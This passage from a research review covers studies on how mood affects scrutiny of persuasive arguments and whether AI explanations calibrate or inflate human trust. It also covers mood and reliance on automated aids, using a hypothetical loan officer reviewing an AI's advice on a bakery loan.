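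When the researchers asked directly how good the arguments were, however, students in both moods rated the strong ones at about 6.0 and the weak ones at about 3.5. Schwarz and colleagues conclude that happy students noticed the quality of the arguments but didn't use it in forming their attitudes. The ratings are also evidence against the idea that a good mood lowers people's standards for an argument. If the same is true of AI explanations, a cheerful officer might accept an AI's advice even though he would rate its reasons as weak if asked about them.

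In a follow-up with 75 women, half had to solve simple arithmetic problems as a distraction while they listened. The original result held among the undistracted students. Distraction removed the advantage of strong arguments among sad students but made no difference to happy ones, as we'd expect if the happy students weren't thinking much about the arguments anyway.

In the original experiment, students who had just relived an unpleasant event rated their mood at 6.1 out of 9 on average, against 7.0 for those who had relived a pleasant one, so the average "sad" student was still above neutral. Either small changes in mood have large effects on thinking, or something about the writing task other than mood affected the results, or the true effect is smaller than the one measured.

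### Instructions and extra time

Bless and his colleagues told the other students in the original experiment that the study was about evaluating arguments, and asked them to pay attention to the arguments' quality. Only strong arguments persuaded the happy students in this group. Since the tape ran at the same speed for everyone, Schwarz and colleagues infer that happy people are able to think about arguments but lack the motivation. They describe being in a bad mood as "functionally equivalent" to receiving the instruction.

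Their own figures don't quite fit that description, because the instruction helped sad students too. The gap between their approval after strong and weak arguments rose from 2.4 points to 4.3. The students also recommended a fee in German marks. Without the instruction, happy students recommended about 5 marks less after strong arguments than after weak ones, while sad students recommended about 5 marks more. With it, happy students recommended 6 marks more after strong arguments and sad students nearly 14 marks more, so the difference between the moods shrank from about 10.6 marks to 7.5 but did not disappear. The instructed happy students' attitudes did depend on the arguments, but 19% of their listed thoughts were favourable whichever version they had heard, so it isn't clear that the instruction worked by making them think more about the content.

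Mackie and Worth concluded the opposite in 1989, that happy people want to process a message but need more time because a good mood uses up some of their capacity. In two experiments with different mood inductions and topics, they compared happy people with people in a neutral mood. When the message stayed on the screen just long enough to read once, argument strength affected neutral readers but not happy ones. When people could read for as long as they liked, happy readers took longer than neutral ones and also responded to argument strength.

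Schwarz and colleagues reply that people told to take as long as they like may also infer that the experimenter wants a considered answer. If so, unlimited time worked like an instruction to pay attention. They admit that their own evidence is ambiguous in the same way, because the instructed students might have spent longer thinking after the tape ended, and nobody measured this. In an experiment by Innes and Ahrens, elated people distinguished strong from weak arguments when they read the message imagining they had to lead a round-table discussion on the issue, but not when they imagined presenting an appraisal of it to a class. It's hard to see why only the first instruction would motivate people.

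For the loan officers, this dispute matters less than the two sides' agreement that happy people weighed arguments well when they had time to reread them or a reason to judge them. A bank officer usually has both. The classic failure to distinguish strong from weak arguments occurred when people heard or read a message once and didn't think its quality was their concern. Those conditions are closer to clearing a long queue of AI recommendations than to reviewing a single difficult case.

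### Reading in one mood and deciding in another

In the experiments so far, the same mood lasted through both reading and judging. Bless and Schwarz separated the two by inducing the mood either before the message or after it, just before people gave their opinion. They also kept people from forming an opinion while listening by asking them about the language of the message. In a second experiment, Bless and Mackie had people either judge the overall quality of the arguments or count them before inducing a mood with a film clip. The table gives average agreement on nine-point scales, as reported by Schwarz and colleagues, with the original experiment at the top for comparison.

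| When the mood began | Happy: strong / weak | Gap | Sad: strong / weak | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the message (original experiment) | 4.6 / 4.7 | −0.1 | 5.4 / 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Before the message | 3.6 / 3.4 | 0.2 | 4.1 / 1.9 | 2.2 |
| After the message | 5.2 / 1.6 | 3.6 | 3.8 / 2.3 | 1.5 |
| After the message and an overall judgement of it | 5.9 / 3.2 | 2.7 | 4.5 / 3.5 | 1.0 |
| After the message and a count of its arguments | 3.9 / 4.1 | −0.2 | 4.1 / 3.1 | 1.0 |

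When people got into a good mood only after hearing the message, they responded more to the quality of the arguments than sad people did. The researchers suggest that happy people take shortcuts both while listening and while deciding. While listening, they skip the details. While deciding, they go by an overall impression, such as "those were pretty good arguments", which works well if they formed it by listening carefully. Sad people go back over the details and recall some of the weaker points in a good case, or the stronger ones in a bad case, so their opinions are less extreme. The second experiment supports this explanation, because happy people responded more to argument quality than sad people only among those who had already formed an overall judgement.

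A good mood doesn't always impair judgement, even in experiments by the researchers who made the classic discovery. If Ines studies the bakery's accounts carefully in the morning and hears good news at lunch, she may be more decisive about the loan in the afternoon and no less accurate. Studies of mood and AI advice usually can't detect this effect if they induce the mood at the start and measure everything at the end.

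### Pleasant messages, other people's opinions and the weather

The messages in these experiments tended to propose things students dislike, such as higher fees and extra exams. Happy students may have skimmed them to protect their mood, as mood-management theory predicts. Wegener, Petty and Smith tested this in *Positive mood can increase or decrease message scrutiny* (1995). In one experiment, happy people scrutinised a message more than neutral people did when it didn't threaten their mood. In another, happy people scrutinised an uplifting message more than sad people did, and a depressing message less.

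This is a serious problem for any general rule that happy people read carelessly. It also makes it doubtful that the classic experiments apply to professional work. A student has to pay the higher fee, but a loan officer loses nothing personally when the bank refuses a stranger, and may find the AI's reasons neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

If happy people think less about arguments, they might rely more on simple cues, such as who is speaking, but the evidence for this is weak. This part of the theory matters most for AI explanations, since the fear is that people will accept an explanation because it looks competent. Mackie and Worth varied whether the speaker was an expert. Happy people relied on expertise only slightly more than people in a neutral mood did, and the difference was only marginally significant. People's impressions of the speaker's expertise depended more on the arguments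 than on the stated credentials.

In one experiment, it was sad people who followed a simple cue, the number of earlier donors. Gerd Bohner and colleagues made 64 people happy or sad by giving them false feedback on an aptitude test. A stranger then asked each of them for money, either for wheelchair ramps (a good cause) or for a separate library for disabled students (a poor one), and showed them a list of 2 or 19 earlier donors. With the short list, 88% of sad people gave to the good cause and 25% to the poor one, while every happy person gave, whichever cause they were asked to support. With the long list, 88% of sad people gave even to the poor cause.

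Schwarz and colleagues suggest that sad people look at all the available evidence, and a long list of donors is some evidence when the stranger offers only one argument. If so, sad users who receive a short AI explanation might be especially interested in whether their colleagues agreed with it. But each percentage comes from only about eight people, so the 25% figure probably represents two people.

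In *Mood-Related Persuasion Depends on (Mis)Attributions*, Sinclair, Mark and Clore (1994) tested whether mood still affects how carefully people scrutinize arguments once they trace the mood to its source. They presented students with arguments for compulsory final exams on days with pleasant or unpleasant weather. When nobody drew attention to the weather, the strength of the arguments mattered only on unpleasant days. When the researchers mentioned the weather first, argument strength mattered on both kinds of day. The reminder therefore seems to have made cheerful students more careful without making gloomy ones less so.

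This would be an easy and useful remedy if it worked. But the study assumes that the weather has a substantial effect on mood, which large surveys have mostly not found. The students did report better moods on pleasant days, which supports this assumption. However, students approached on the same day also share other influences, such as the news and how close their exams are, so the comparison is weaker than one that assigns a mood to each person at random.

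### Lies, nonsense and false memories

Joseph Forgas has gone further than anyone in arguing from this research that good moods generally make people gullible. In his 2025 chapter, he suggests that professionals whose work depends on judging trustworthiness could learn about this effect in training. The experiments he describes come almost entirely from his own laboratory.

His most relevant experiment, with Rebekah East in 2008, tested whether mood affects how well people detect lies. Participants watched a film that put them in a good, neutral or bad mood, then saw videos of people denying a theft. Half of the denials were lies, and the speakers could win free cinema tickets if the viewers believed them. Sad viewers were significantly better than the others at identifying the guilty, and were the only group to detect deception better than chance.

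The videos included both honest and dishonest denials, so this is better evidence than his studies in which sad people merely trusted everything less. The task still differs from judging AI explanations. People who lie on video may give themselves away by their manner, and viewers can't check anything they say. Neutral viewers did no better than chance, which shows how little useful information they had. An officer with the accounts in front of her has better evidence, but it only helps if she looks at it.

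Forgas reports similar results for memory. Students saw an intruder confront a lecturer in a staged incident. A week later the researchers put them in a good or bad mood and asked them questions containing false details, such as a brown coat the intruder hadn't worn. Students in a bad mood were much less likely to remember the false details as real. In a signal detection analysis, they were also better at telling true details from false ones, which suggests that they weren't just more reluctant to say yes.

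Other experiments in the chapter are harder to interpret. People in good moods found more meaning in random New Age sentences, invented psychological jargon and abstract paintings. There is no correct rating for how meaningful an abstract painting is, so the painting results can show that happy people are more generous but not that they are more gullible. Forgas also reports that happy people had a lower sensitivity, or d′, for the nonsense sentences. But he describes only nonsense sentences, and calculating d′ would require some sensible ones for comparison.

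A further experiment with Alex Koch offers better support for the idea that happy people rely on simple cues. Participants judged whether 30 obscure claims, printed in either high or low contrast, were true. People in good moods were more inclined to believe the easily readable claims, but people in bad moods weren't. Half of the claims were true, so the experiment could also have tested whether sad people were more accurate, but the chapter doesn't report that comparison. It matters because ignoring an irrelevant cue helps only if people replace it with something better. Smooth, well-formatted AI explanations provide much the same cue as high-contrast print, so this is one of the more useful findings to test on AI.

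### How large is the effect?

Mood inductions seem to work. *The manipulation of affect* (Joseph, Chan and colleagues, 2020) combined 874 samples with 53,509 participants and found that inductions changed reported feelings by an average of 1.32 standard deviations. The effect varied with the method, the emotion and the participants' gender, and people reacted more strongly to negative material than to positive. Results also vary a lot within a single method. In *Emotional impact of using different sensory modalities for autobiographical activation* (2025), recalling happy events changed positive feelings by about 0.70 standard deviations across eight procedures, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 1.16.

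Some of the reported change in mood may be politeness, since a person who has just watched a sad film can guess what the researcher expects when asked how they feel. Fernández-Aguilar, Navarro-Bravo and colleagues (2019) raise this possibility in *How effective are films in inducing positive and negative emotional states?*, a meta-analysis of 45 studies of film clips. Such demand effects probably distort the mood ratings more than the results on persuasion, because each participant hears only one version of the arguments and would have to guess that researchers expect sad people to resist weak arguments and happy people to accept them. But if the ratings exaggerate how much mood changed, something other than mood may explain more of the results on persuasion.

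The figure of 1.32 also does not measure thinking. Any effect on scrutiny has to come through the change in feelings, so it should usually be smaller, as with the effect of sunshine on life satisfaction.

Small samples are a bigger worry than demand effects. The original experiment by Bless and his colleagues divided 87 students into nine groups of about ten. With groups that small, the difference between the two gaps must reach roughly 1.25 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If a good mood shrinks the gap by half a standard deviation, a substantial effect, an experiment of this size would detect it only about one time in eight, and significant results would overstate it about threefold on average. If journals mostly publish significant results, most published estimates of such an effect will be exaggerated.

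About seven experiments had produced the pattern by the time Schwarz and colleagues called it "a robust and reliably replicable finding". These successes are less reassuring because the groups had only about ten participants each. Such a run would require a huge true effect, unless other experiments failed and stayed unpublished or the researchers had some freedom in choosing which analyses to report.

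In a field experiment they also cite, Bohner approached 52 people at a public telephone and asked to make a call before them. Half of them had just found a one-mark coin there. Among those who hadn't found a coin, 92% agreed when given a good reason and 39% when given none. Among those who had, the figures were 75% and 50%. The effect of giving a reason didn't differ significantly between the two groups, so the experiment doesn't establish that good moods make people less attentive to reasons, even though the reason made a significant difference only to people without a coin.

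Later results are mixed. In a dissertation experiment with 183 participants, *Negative Affect as a Danger Signal* (Hughes, 2006), people in a neutral mood distinguished strong from weak messages, while people in a negative mood did not. That contradicts the claim that a bad mood signals a problem and so prompts closer reading. Ziegler and Diehl, in *Mood and Multiple Source Characteristics*, list studies on both sides and conclude that evidence is lacking that good moods cause heuristic processing in persuasion. Their conclusion fits the weak results on expertise and the donor list. Happy people who ignore the arguments may just be giving a vaguely favourable answer rather than relying on something else.

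*Meta-Analysis of Anger and Persuasion* (Walter, Tukachinsky and colleagues, 2018) combined 55 studies with 6,805 participants and found that, on average, anger had almost no effect on attitudes. Strong arguments did better than weak ones only at lower levels of anger. This is roughly what Tiedens and Linton's certainty theory predicts, and it goes against the idea that any unpleasant feeling makes people more careful. However, the result for argument strength comes from comparing different studies, which is less reliable than varying anger and argument strength together in one experiment. In persuasion research, the message itself also often causes the anger, and a user who is angry at the AI may behave differently from one who is angry about something unrelated.

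There appears to be no large preregistered replication of the basic mood-by-argument-strength experiment. The closest comparison is the experiments on mood and life satisfaction, whose effects shrank to a small fraction of their original size in much larger replications. Mood's effect on scrutiny could hold up better, since scrutiny is a different outcome. But the early persuasion experiments come from the same period, used similar mood inductions and had equally small groups, so their effects would likely shrink too.

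I suspect that mood sometimes changes how people weigh arguments, mostly when they have little time or reason to judge them, and that the typical effect is much smaller than the early experiments suggest. Testing this would take far larger studies. If strong arguments raised agreement by half a standard deviation among sad people and half as much among happy people, an experiment would need about 500 people in each of its four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

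## Experiments on whether AI explanations calibrate or inflate trust

The AI's explanation could have helped Ines and Robert catch its mistake, since either of them could have checked the claim of "falling revenue" by opening the accounts. Explanations calibrate trust when users check the reasons, find that some don't hold up, and reject the advice that depends on them. But explanations could also inflate trust. Three sensible reasons make a system look competent, and an officer who has just read them may see less need to open the accounts.

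If explanations calibrate trust, people should follow wrong advice less often while still following right advice, so their discrimination between the two should rise. If explanations inflate trust, people should follow both more often, and discrimination should stay about the same or fall.

Accuracy alone can't tell us which is happening. In yes-or-no decisions, where rejecting wrong advice always produces the right answer, an explanation changes accuracy by

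$$\Delta_{\text{accuracy}} = p\,\Delta_{\text{right}} - (1-p)\,\Delta_{\text{wrong}}$$

p is the share of advice that is correct, and the two terms on the right-hand side are the changes in how often people follow correct and incorrect advice. Suppose an explanation makes people 10 points more likely to follow any advice. Their accuracy rises by 5 points if the AI is correct 75% of the time, but doesn't change if it is correct half the time. The same uncritical behaviour can therefore look like a success in one experiment and a failure in another, depending on how accurate the researchers made the AI.

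### Early experiments and pooled results

In 2020 Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues compared confidence scores with explanations of which factors influenced the AI's prediction. The scores brought people's trust closer to the AI's reliability, but the explanations didn't. Even the scores, however, didn't improve the accuracy of people's decisions. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) attribute this to people still being unable to tell right answers from wrong ones when the answers had the same confidence score.

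A year later, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether or not the advice was right. This finding became the standard evidence that explanations inflate trust.

In 2023, however, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with an AI's help and found that explanations reduced overreliance when they saved enough work. They argued that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain from it, so an explanation should reduce overreliance when it makes checking much easier. Fok and Weld similarly argue that explanations help only when they let people verify the answer.

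Pooled analyses give little support to the hope that explanations calibrate trust. In 2022 Max Schemmer and colleagues combined earlier experiments and found that explanations did not reliably improve decisions compared with the AI's prediction alone. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. That analysis covers human-AI teams in general, but explanations were supposed to prevent this failure.

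An average effect near zero could mean that explanations do nothing, or that they help in some tasks and mislead in others. Some experiments have found clear benefits. Benedikt Leichtmann and colleagues, for instance, found that explanations improved decisions in a mushroom-picking task at a public art festival.

### Harmful switches and unfair job scores

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, asked 200 people to judge whether each of twelve cars was worth more than $15,000. The researchers compared people's judgements before and after they saw an AI's recommendation. About half the participants also saw which features of the car had influenced the recommendation. The underlying model was 98% accurate, so the researchers tampered with some of its input data until it was right only half the time, which meant that participants gained nothing by agreeing with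 it uncritically.

The researchers counted harmful switches, in which a participant abandoned a right answer for the AI's wrong one, and helpful switches, in which a participant abandoned a wrong answer for the AI's right one. Over twelve cars, the average participant made 1.0 harmful switches and 0.6 helpful ones, so the advice made people slightly less accurate.

Matschak and colleagues argue that explanations have opposing effects. In their statistical model, among people who thought the AI equally competent and equally responsible for the outcome, those who found it more transparent made fewer harmful switches. But people who found it more transparent also tended to think it more competent and more responsible, and both beliefs were associated with more harmful switches. This indirect link was stronger than the direct one. This is plausible, since people who feel that the machine is responsible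 for a decision have less reason to check it.

The evidence is weaker than this account suggests. Participants rated the AI after finishing all twelve tasks, so those who had followed it often may have called it competent because they had followed it. The researchers randomized only whether people saw explanations, and the correlation between seeing them and harmful switches was just 0.105. That is about 0.3 extra harmful switches per person, a difference that chance could easily produce with 200 participants.

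*Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer evidence of inflation. In the study, 218 people rated six applicants for an insurance and finance job, using each applicant's CV and an AI's suitability score. The scores were accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three. Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how each of five features had raised or lowered the score. For the applicants whose scores were too low, the charts were also too negative. One showed a negative bar for English skills and a strongly negative one for the final grade, although the CV on the same page described a fluent English speaker with an above-average grade.

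People who saw the charts stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than people who didn't, by roughly a third of a standard deviation. The researchers had expected the charts to expose those scores. For accurate scores, the charts made no significant difference. The charts made people feel they understood the system better, but didn't make the inaccurate scores more surprising to them.

This interaction between explanations and accuracy came from an exploratory analysis, after the planned test of how explanations would help had failed. The paper reports a p-value below .001, but its test statistic corresponds to about .007. The result still deserves attention because it is the pattern we would expect if explanations inflate trust, and it appeared in a task where checking only required participants to compare a bar with a line on a CV.

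On average, people in this study moved 27 points away from inaccurate scores and only 15 points away from accurate ones. They were already using the CVs to correct the AI, and the explanations made them correct it less.

### Trust ratings without knowing the answer

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment on how people rate an AI's trustworthiness, rather than what they decide. In it, 418 people in the UK looked at 15 images of skin lesions. Each image came with the AI's melanoma score, a score for how reliable that prediction was, and a heat map of the areas that had most influenced the prediction. Everyone saw all three, so the study can't show whether explanations are better than none. The researchers varied how they introduced the system and which set of cases people saw, since the AI did better on some sets than on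 others.

The most detailed introduction warned participants that rotating or blurring an image could greatly change the AI's output. This warning led to different ratings of individual cases than a minimal introduction did, although the effect wasn't consistent across analyses. Showing participants examples of confident or unconfident predictions made little difference. The researchers also did not find that calibration improved with experience, which isn't very surprising because participants never learned the correct diagnoses.

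The set of cases people saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well they calibrated their trust in individual predictions, far more than the introduction did. Ventura and colleagues conclude that people picked up on how well the AI was performing. But they measured calibration as the distance between a person's rating and benchmarks that mostly depended on the AI's performance on that person's cases. Even if everyone had given a rating of 70%, that distance would still have varied from set to set. The set of cases explained only about 6% of the variation in the raw trust ratings. The results therefore provide little evidence that people can calibrate their trust from an explanation panel alone.

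### Written rationales and citations

Large language models can explain any answer in fluent prose, which could make both hypotheses more important. A written explanation can point to a specific fact that the user can check, but it can also sound just as convincing when the answer is wrong.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes another preregistered experiment, which gave 320 people predictions from GPT-4o about whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Some people saw only the prediction, while others also saw a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive rationale. The rationale appeared word by word to encourage people to read it. Each participant made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether they had been right.

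The rationales had no significant effect on accuracy. Neutral ones made people follow the AI significantly more often than the prediction alone did, and mildly persuasive ones nearly did. In an exploratory analysis, the extra agreement was at least as large when the AI was wrong as when it was right. Extremely persuasive rationales increased agreement less, perhaps because their exaggerated language put people off. About 30% of participants who saw only the prediction did better than the AI, compared with 31% of those with neutral rationales and 23% of those with persuasive ones, but these differences weren't statistically significant.

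This looks like mild inflation of trust despite regular feedback. It resembles the result of the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, where written explanations led people to use correct advice more often but didn't help them reject incorrect advice.

Citations seem to have a much larger effect on doctors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When they had started with a wrong answer, they adopted the model's correct answer 34% of the time if it had no citation and 77% of the time if it had one. When they had started with the right answer, they kept it over the model's wrong one 92% of the time without a citation but only 35% of the time with one.

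Citations raised the rate of switching to right answers by 43 points and the rate of abandoning right answers by 57, so the gap between the two rates fell from 26 points to 12. The study compared answers that had citations with answers that didn't, so the questions may have differed in other ways too, but a difference this large among trained professionals is hard to dismiss.

Yet *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that sources reduced reliance on incorrect answers. Both results could be right, because a suspicious reader can check a citation, while a trusting reader may take its presence as a reason not to check. How often people follow advice doesn't show whether they checked the sources.

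Expertise may offer some protection against relying too much on AI, though the results on citations suggest that this protection has limits. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues in which explanations from language models led lay people to defer to the AI too much, while experienced physicians were better at resisting its errors.

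### Answers that users cannot check

Palod and colleagues showed high school graduates eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, deliberately chosen to be too hard for them. Each problem came with an AI's answer, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned extra money for being right. Each of the five groups of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation.

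The paper concludes that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only explanations with arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Its figures don't fully support this. The table gives the reported rates for right answers, along with rates for wrong answers calculated from each group's overall accuracy.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Discrimination |
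|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 53.3% | 7.6 points |
| Summary of the AI's reasoning | 64.6% | 52.2% | 12.4 points |
| Explanation arguing for the answer | 75.0% | 58.4% | 16.6 points |
| The AI's full reasoning trace | 76.0% | 55.2% | 20.8 points |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

People were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when they saw any kind of explanation than when they saw only the answer. Those shown full reasoning traces did as well as those shown two-sided arguments, and the two groups also had nearly identical sensitivity (a d′ of about 0.58 and 0.54). The groups differed mainly in how willing they were to call an answer correct, which matters when accepting a wrong answer could do harm.

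None of these differences is reliable, because each group judged only about 100 right and 100 wrong answers, which gives each discrimination figure a margin of error of around 14 points either way. The results are consistent with explanations helping a little or not at all. Even the two groups with the best discrimination accepted 47% and 55% of the wrong answers, which shows how poorly people judge answers when they have nothing to check them against.

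### Which errors people notice

Most of these experiments infer how closely people scrutinize explanations from the decisions they make. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, instead asked people directly whether an AI's reasoning contained an error. Each of 800 participants saw one image with a short description of a social situation, the AI's moral verdict on it, and a chain of reasoning. The researchers left some chains intact and inserted a single type of error into the others.

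People reported an error in 69% of reasoning chains that contradicted themselves and 66% of those that invented a detail. They reported one in only 39% of chains that left out a crucial step, compared with 16% of chains that had no error. Omissions are harder to notice because nothing on the page looks wrong. They were also the most common flaw in the unaltered reasoning that Park and colleagues examined from six AI models.

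The error in the bakery case is also an omission, since all three of the AI's reasons are true. To catch the mistake, an officer would have to ask what the list leaves out.

People who missed an error agreed with the verdict and trusted the system about as much as people who had seen sound reasoning. On seven-point scales, those who missed the error averaged 4.1 for agreement and 3.1 for trust, compared with 3.3 and 2.0 among those who noticed it. We'd expect this if scrutiny determines whether an explanation calibrates trust. But the researchers didn't control who noticed the errors. Someone who disliked the verdict from the start may have looked harder for a flaw, or just said there was one.

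Confident wording also reduced the share of people who reported an error, from 47% with neutral wording to 41%, but did not significantly affect agreement or trust. Park and colleagues describe this as suppressed scrutiny. These percentages are too low to be averages over the flawed chains alone, and seem to include the sound chains, where reporting an error was a mistake. Confident wording may have made people worse at spotting errors or less willing to report any. To tell which, we'd need separate results for sound and flawed chains under each kind of wording.

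The layout of the reasoning also affects how well people find errors. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026), 50 people looked for errors in six formats, ranging from a bare answer to elaborate plans and templates. Participants most often preferred a format in which the AI wrote a plan and then carried it out, but they found the faulty step in only 57% of the flawed examples in that format, compared with 95% in plain step-by-step reasoning.

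Lim and colleagues also stress that people raised more false alarms with the formats they favoured (around 20%) than with plain steps (8%). Each participant judged each format only once, so these rates represent about five false alarms in one format and two in another. The difference in finding errors is much larger and more convincing, and it suggests that asking users which explanation they like is a poor way to choose one that helps them catch mistakes.

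### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

The strongest recent evidence for calibration comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). They tested written rationales on two very different tasks and got results that differed greatly between them.

Two experiments asked people to find the missing panel of a visual pattern. In the first, 27 people answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation, and could change their own answer each time. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after they saw the AI's answer and was 49% after the explanation. Their confidence barely changed after the AI's answer but rose after the explanation. In the second experiment, with 100 people, those who saw written rationales accepted 84% of the AI's right answers. When the AI was wrong, they found the correct solution only 16% of the time,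 compared with 38% for people who saw the AI's probability for each option. The differences between the kinds of support narrowly missed statistical significance.

In the other task, 80 people answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right 60% of the time. When people saw only its answer, they accepted 63% of its right answers and recovered from 28% of its errors. Written rationales from a language model raised these figures to 89% and 48%. People's accuracy rose from 49% to 73%, which was better than the AI alone.

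So the rationales improved both halves of the problem, which inflated trust alone can't explain. Each group had only 20 people, and the paper reports the same test statistic for accuracy and recovery from errors, so one of them may be a copying mistake. The accuracy advantage is too large to ignore, but it needs to be replicated in a larger sample. Explanations written by human experts produced a smaller improvement, with accuracy of 56%, so the benefit may depend on how a rationale is written.

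The effort needed to check an explanation may account for this. An LSAT question is already in words, so a rationale can identify the sentence that rules out an option, and the reader can look at it. A written description of a visual pattern is harder to use because the reader has to translate it back into shapes and test it against every panel. For some people, that may be as much work as solving the puzzle. This account fits the results of Cohen and colleagues and those of Vasconcelos and colleagues. But the comparison doesn't prove it, because Cohen and colleagues didn't measure this effort and their two tasks differed in many other ways, including the AI models used.

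Longer explanations can be harder to check. In interviews for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), users described language models' reasoning as too long, repetitive and hard to follow. Some checked individual steps with a web search or their own knowledge instead. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* similarly found in four user studies from 2025 that people had more trouble understanding raw reasoning traces than summaries or explanations written afterwards. A summary takes less time to read, but it may leave out the step where the AI went wrong.

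Making an AI's scores easy to check isn't enough to calibrate trust, and an explanation that makes checking easier can also make it seem less worthwhile. The job applicants' CVs were on the same page as the misleading charts, but people who saw the charts still stayed closer to the bad scores than people who didn't. Perhaps they had little reason to care about fictional applicants, or perhaps the charts gave them the impression that the system had already done the checking.

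### How much depends on scrutiny

These results suggest that scrutiny matters a lot in some tasks and very little in others. When users have no independent evidence and can't solve the problem themselves, as in the exam study, even a careful reader can only look for contradictions within the explanation. When an error is obvious, most people will catch it without much effort. Scrutiny should matter most when the evidence is available but easy to skip, as with the applicants' CVs and the bakery's accounts. If mood affects reliance by changing scrutiny, its effect should be largest in these tasks.

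The evidence for this is mostly indirect, because few of the studies measured scrutiny well. Marusich and colleagues timed people's decisions, but only from the point when the whole rationale had appeared, so their figures leave out much of the reading. People took longest after extremely persuasive rationales, but they may have been checking the argument or just puzzling over its overblown style. Ventura and colleagues used the time people took to complete the study as a rough measure of effort, and it didn't predict their trust. Matschak and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure careful or intuitive thinking directly, and recommend tracking eye or mouse movements.

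Asking people to find errors, as Park and Lim and their colleagues did, measures the result of scrutiny more directly, but it also alerts people that something may be wrong. In the persuasion experiments, a similar instruction was enough to make happy students respond to the quality of arguments. Error-finding tasks may therefore overestimate how much people notice in ordinary use and hide differences that mood would otherwise cause.

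A convincing test would randomly vary whether people see an explanation, whether the advice is right, and how much reason or time people have to check it. If explanations work by helping people scrutinize advice, they should improve people's ability to tell right advice from wrong mainly when they have a reason to check. If explanations mostly make the AI seem competent, they should increase agreement among people who have no reason to check. None of the recent experiments described here combines all three manipulations.

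These experiments also provide almost no evidence about mood. Matschak, Hunsicker, Ventura, Marusich and their colleagues variously recorded participants' age, experience, knowledge of AI and general attitudes to technology, but none reports measuring how participants felt before the task. Reinhard, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction*, reviewed 107 experiments using a framework that traces how explanations affect users' inner reactions, then their behaviour, and then the consequences of that behaviour. The framework allows for feelings among those reactions, but the review's highlighted examples are understanding, trust, transparency and mental load.

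Random assignment spreads cheerful and gloomy people roughly evenly across the groups, so leaving mood out doesn't invalidate the average results. But an average could hide opposite effects. Suppose explanations raise discrimination by 10 points in people who check them and lower it by 10 points in people who don't. If half of the participants check, the average effect is zero, and a change in mood that stopped some of them from checking would make it negative.

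Researchers could look for signs of this in data they already have. If an explanation helps some people and misleads others, scores should usually be more spread out among people who saw it than among those who didn't. Ventura and colleagues ran this test on their introductions to the skin-lesion system and found no significant difference in spread. That is mild evidence against large hidden differences in how people responded to the introductions. The test couldn't measure how much people differ in their response to explanations, because everyone saw the same explanation panel.

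## Experiments on mood and reliance on advisers and automated aids

Other researchers have put people in a mood or emotional state and then given them advice with few or no reasons attached. These experiments test whether a feeling from an unrelated source changes how much people rely on an adviser, but not whether mood changes how people read an explanation. When there is no argument to examine, mood has to affect reliance through something else, such as liking for the adviser or confidence in one's own judgement.

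### Happiness and an X-ray screening aid

In *Affective Processes in Human–Automation Interactions*, Merritt (2011) showed people video clips chosen to put them in a good or bad mood, then had them screen X-ray images with advice from a fictitious automated system. At five points, Merritt measured how much they trusted, liked and relied on the system, and how accurate they thought the system and they themselves were.

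Happier people trusted and liked the system more throughout the task. Early on, liking was the only measure that significantly predicted reliance, and later trust predicted it. People's beliefs about the system's accuracy had no significant direct effect on reliance at any point. If Ines's bank had just installed its AI, a football win might therefore make her like the system more and follow it more often in her first few days of using it.

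The path from happiness to reliance is not certain. Merritt chose which clips people saw but only measured their liking and trust, so people who are fond of gadgets might both like the aid and rely on it without the liking causing the reliance. The statistical model also included people's reported feelings. If the result depends partly on who reported being happy, rather than only on who saw the cheerful clips, naturally cheerful people could account for some of it.

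Merritt suggests that designers could use good moods to help people like a new system. This would be useful only if people relied on the system too little, because a cheerful film should increase reliance on a bad aid as much as on a good one.

A later experiment, reported in *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, supports part of this account. People screened X-rays with advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. Among those who used the advice, people who liked the aid better than the person shifted towards it during the first half of the task. In the second half, neither liking nor trust made a significant difference. Early liking therefore seems to matter, but this experiment does not show whether mood produces it.

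The closest thing to a repeat of the 2011 experiment is Shirase's (2026) dissertation, *Emotional Tides in the Sea of Automation*, which Merritt supervised. Shirase tried to induce happiness, interest, anger, sadness or fear in people who used an X-ray screening aid. The inductions worked for some of these emotions, but emotion had no significant relationship with trust in the aid or reliance on it. People's general propensity to trust, a lasting trait, strongly predicted how much they trusted the aid at the start.

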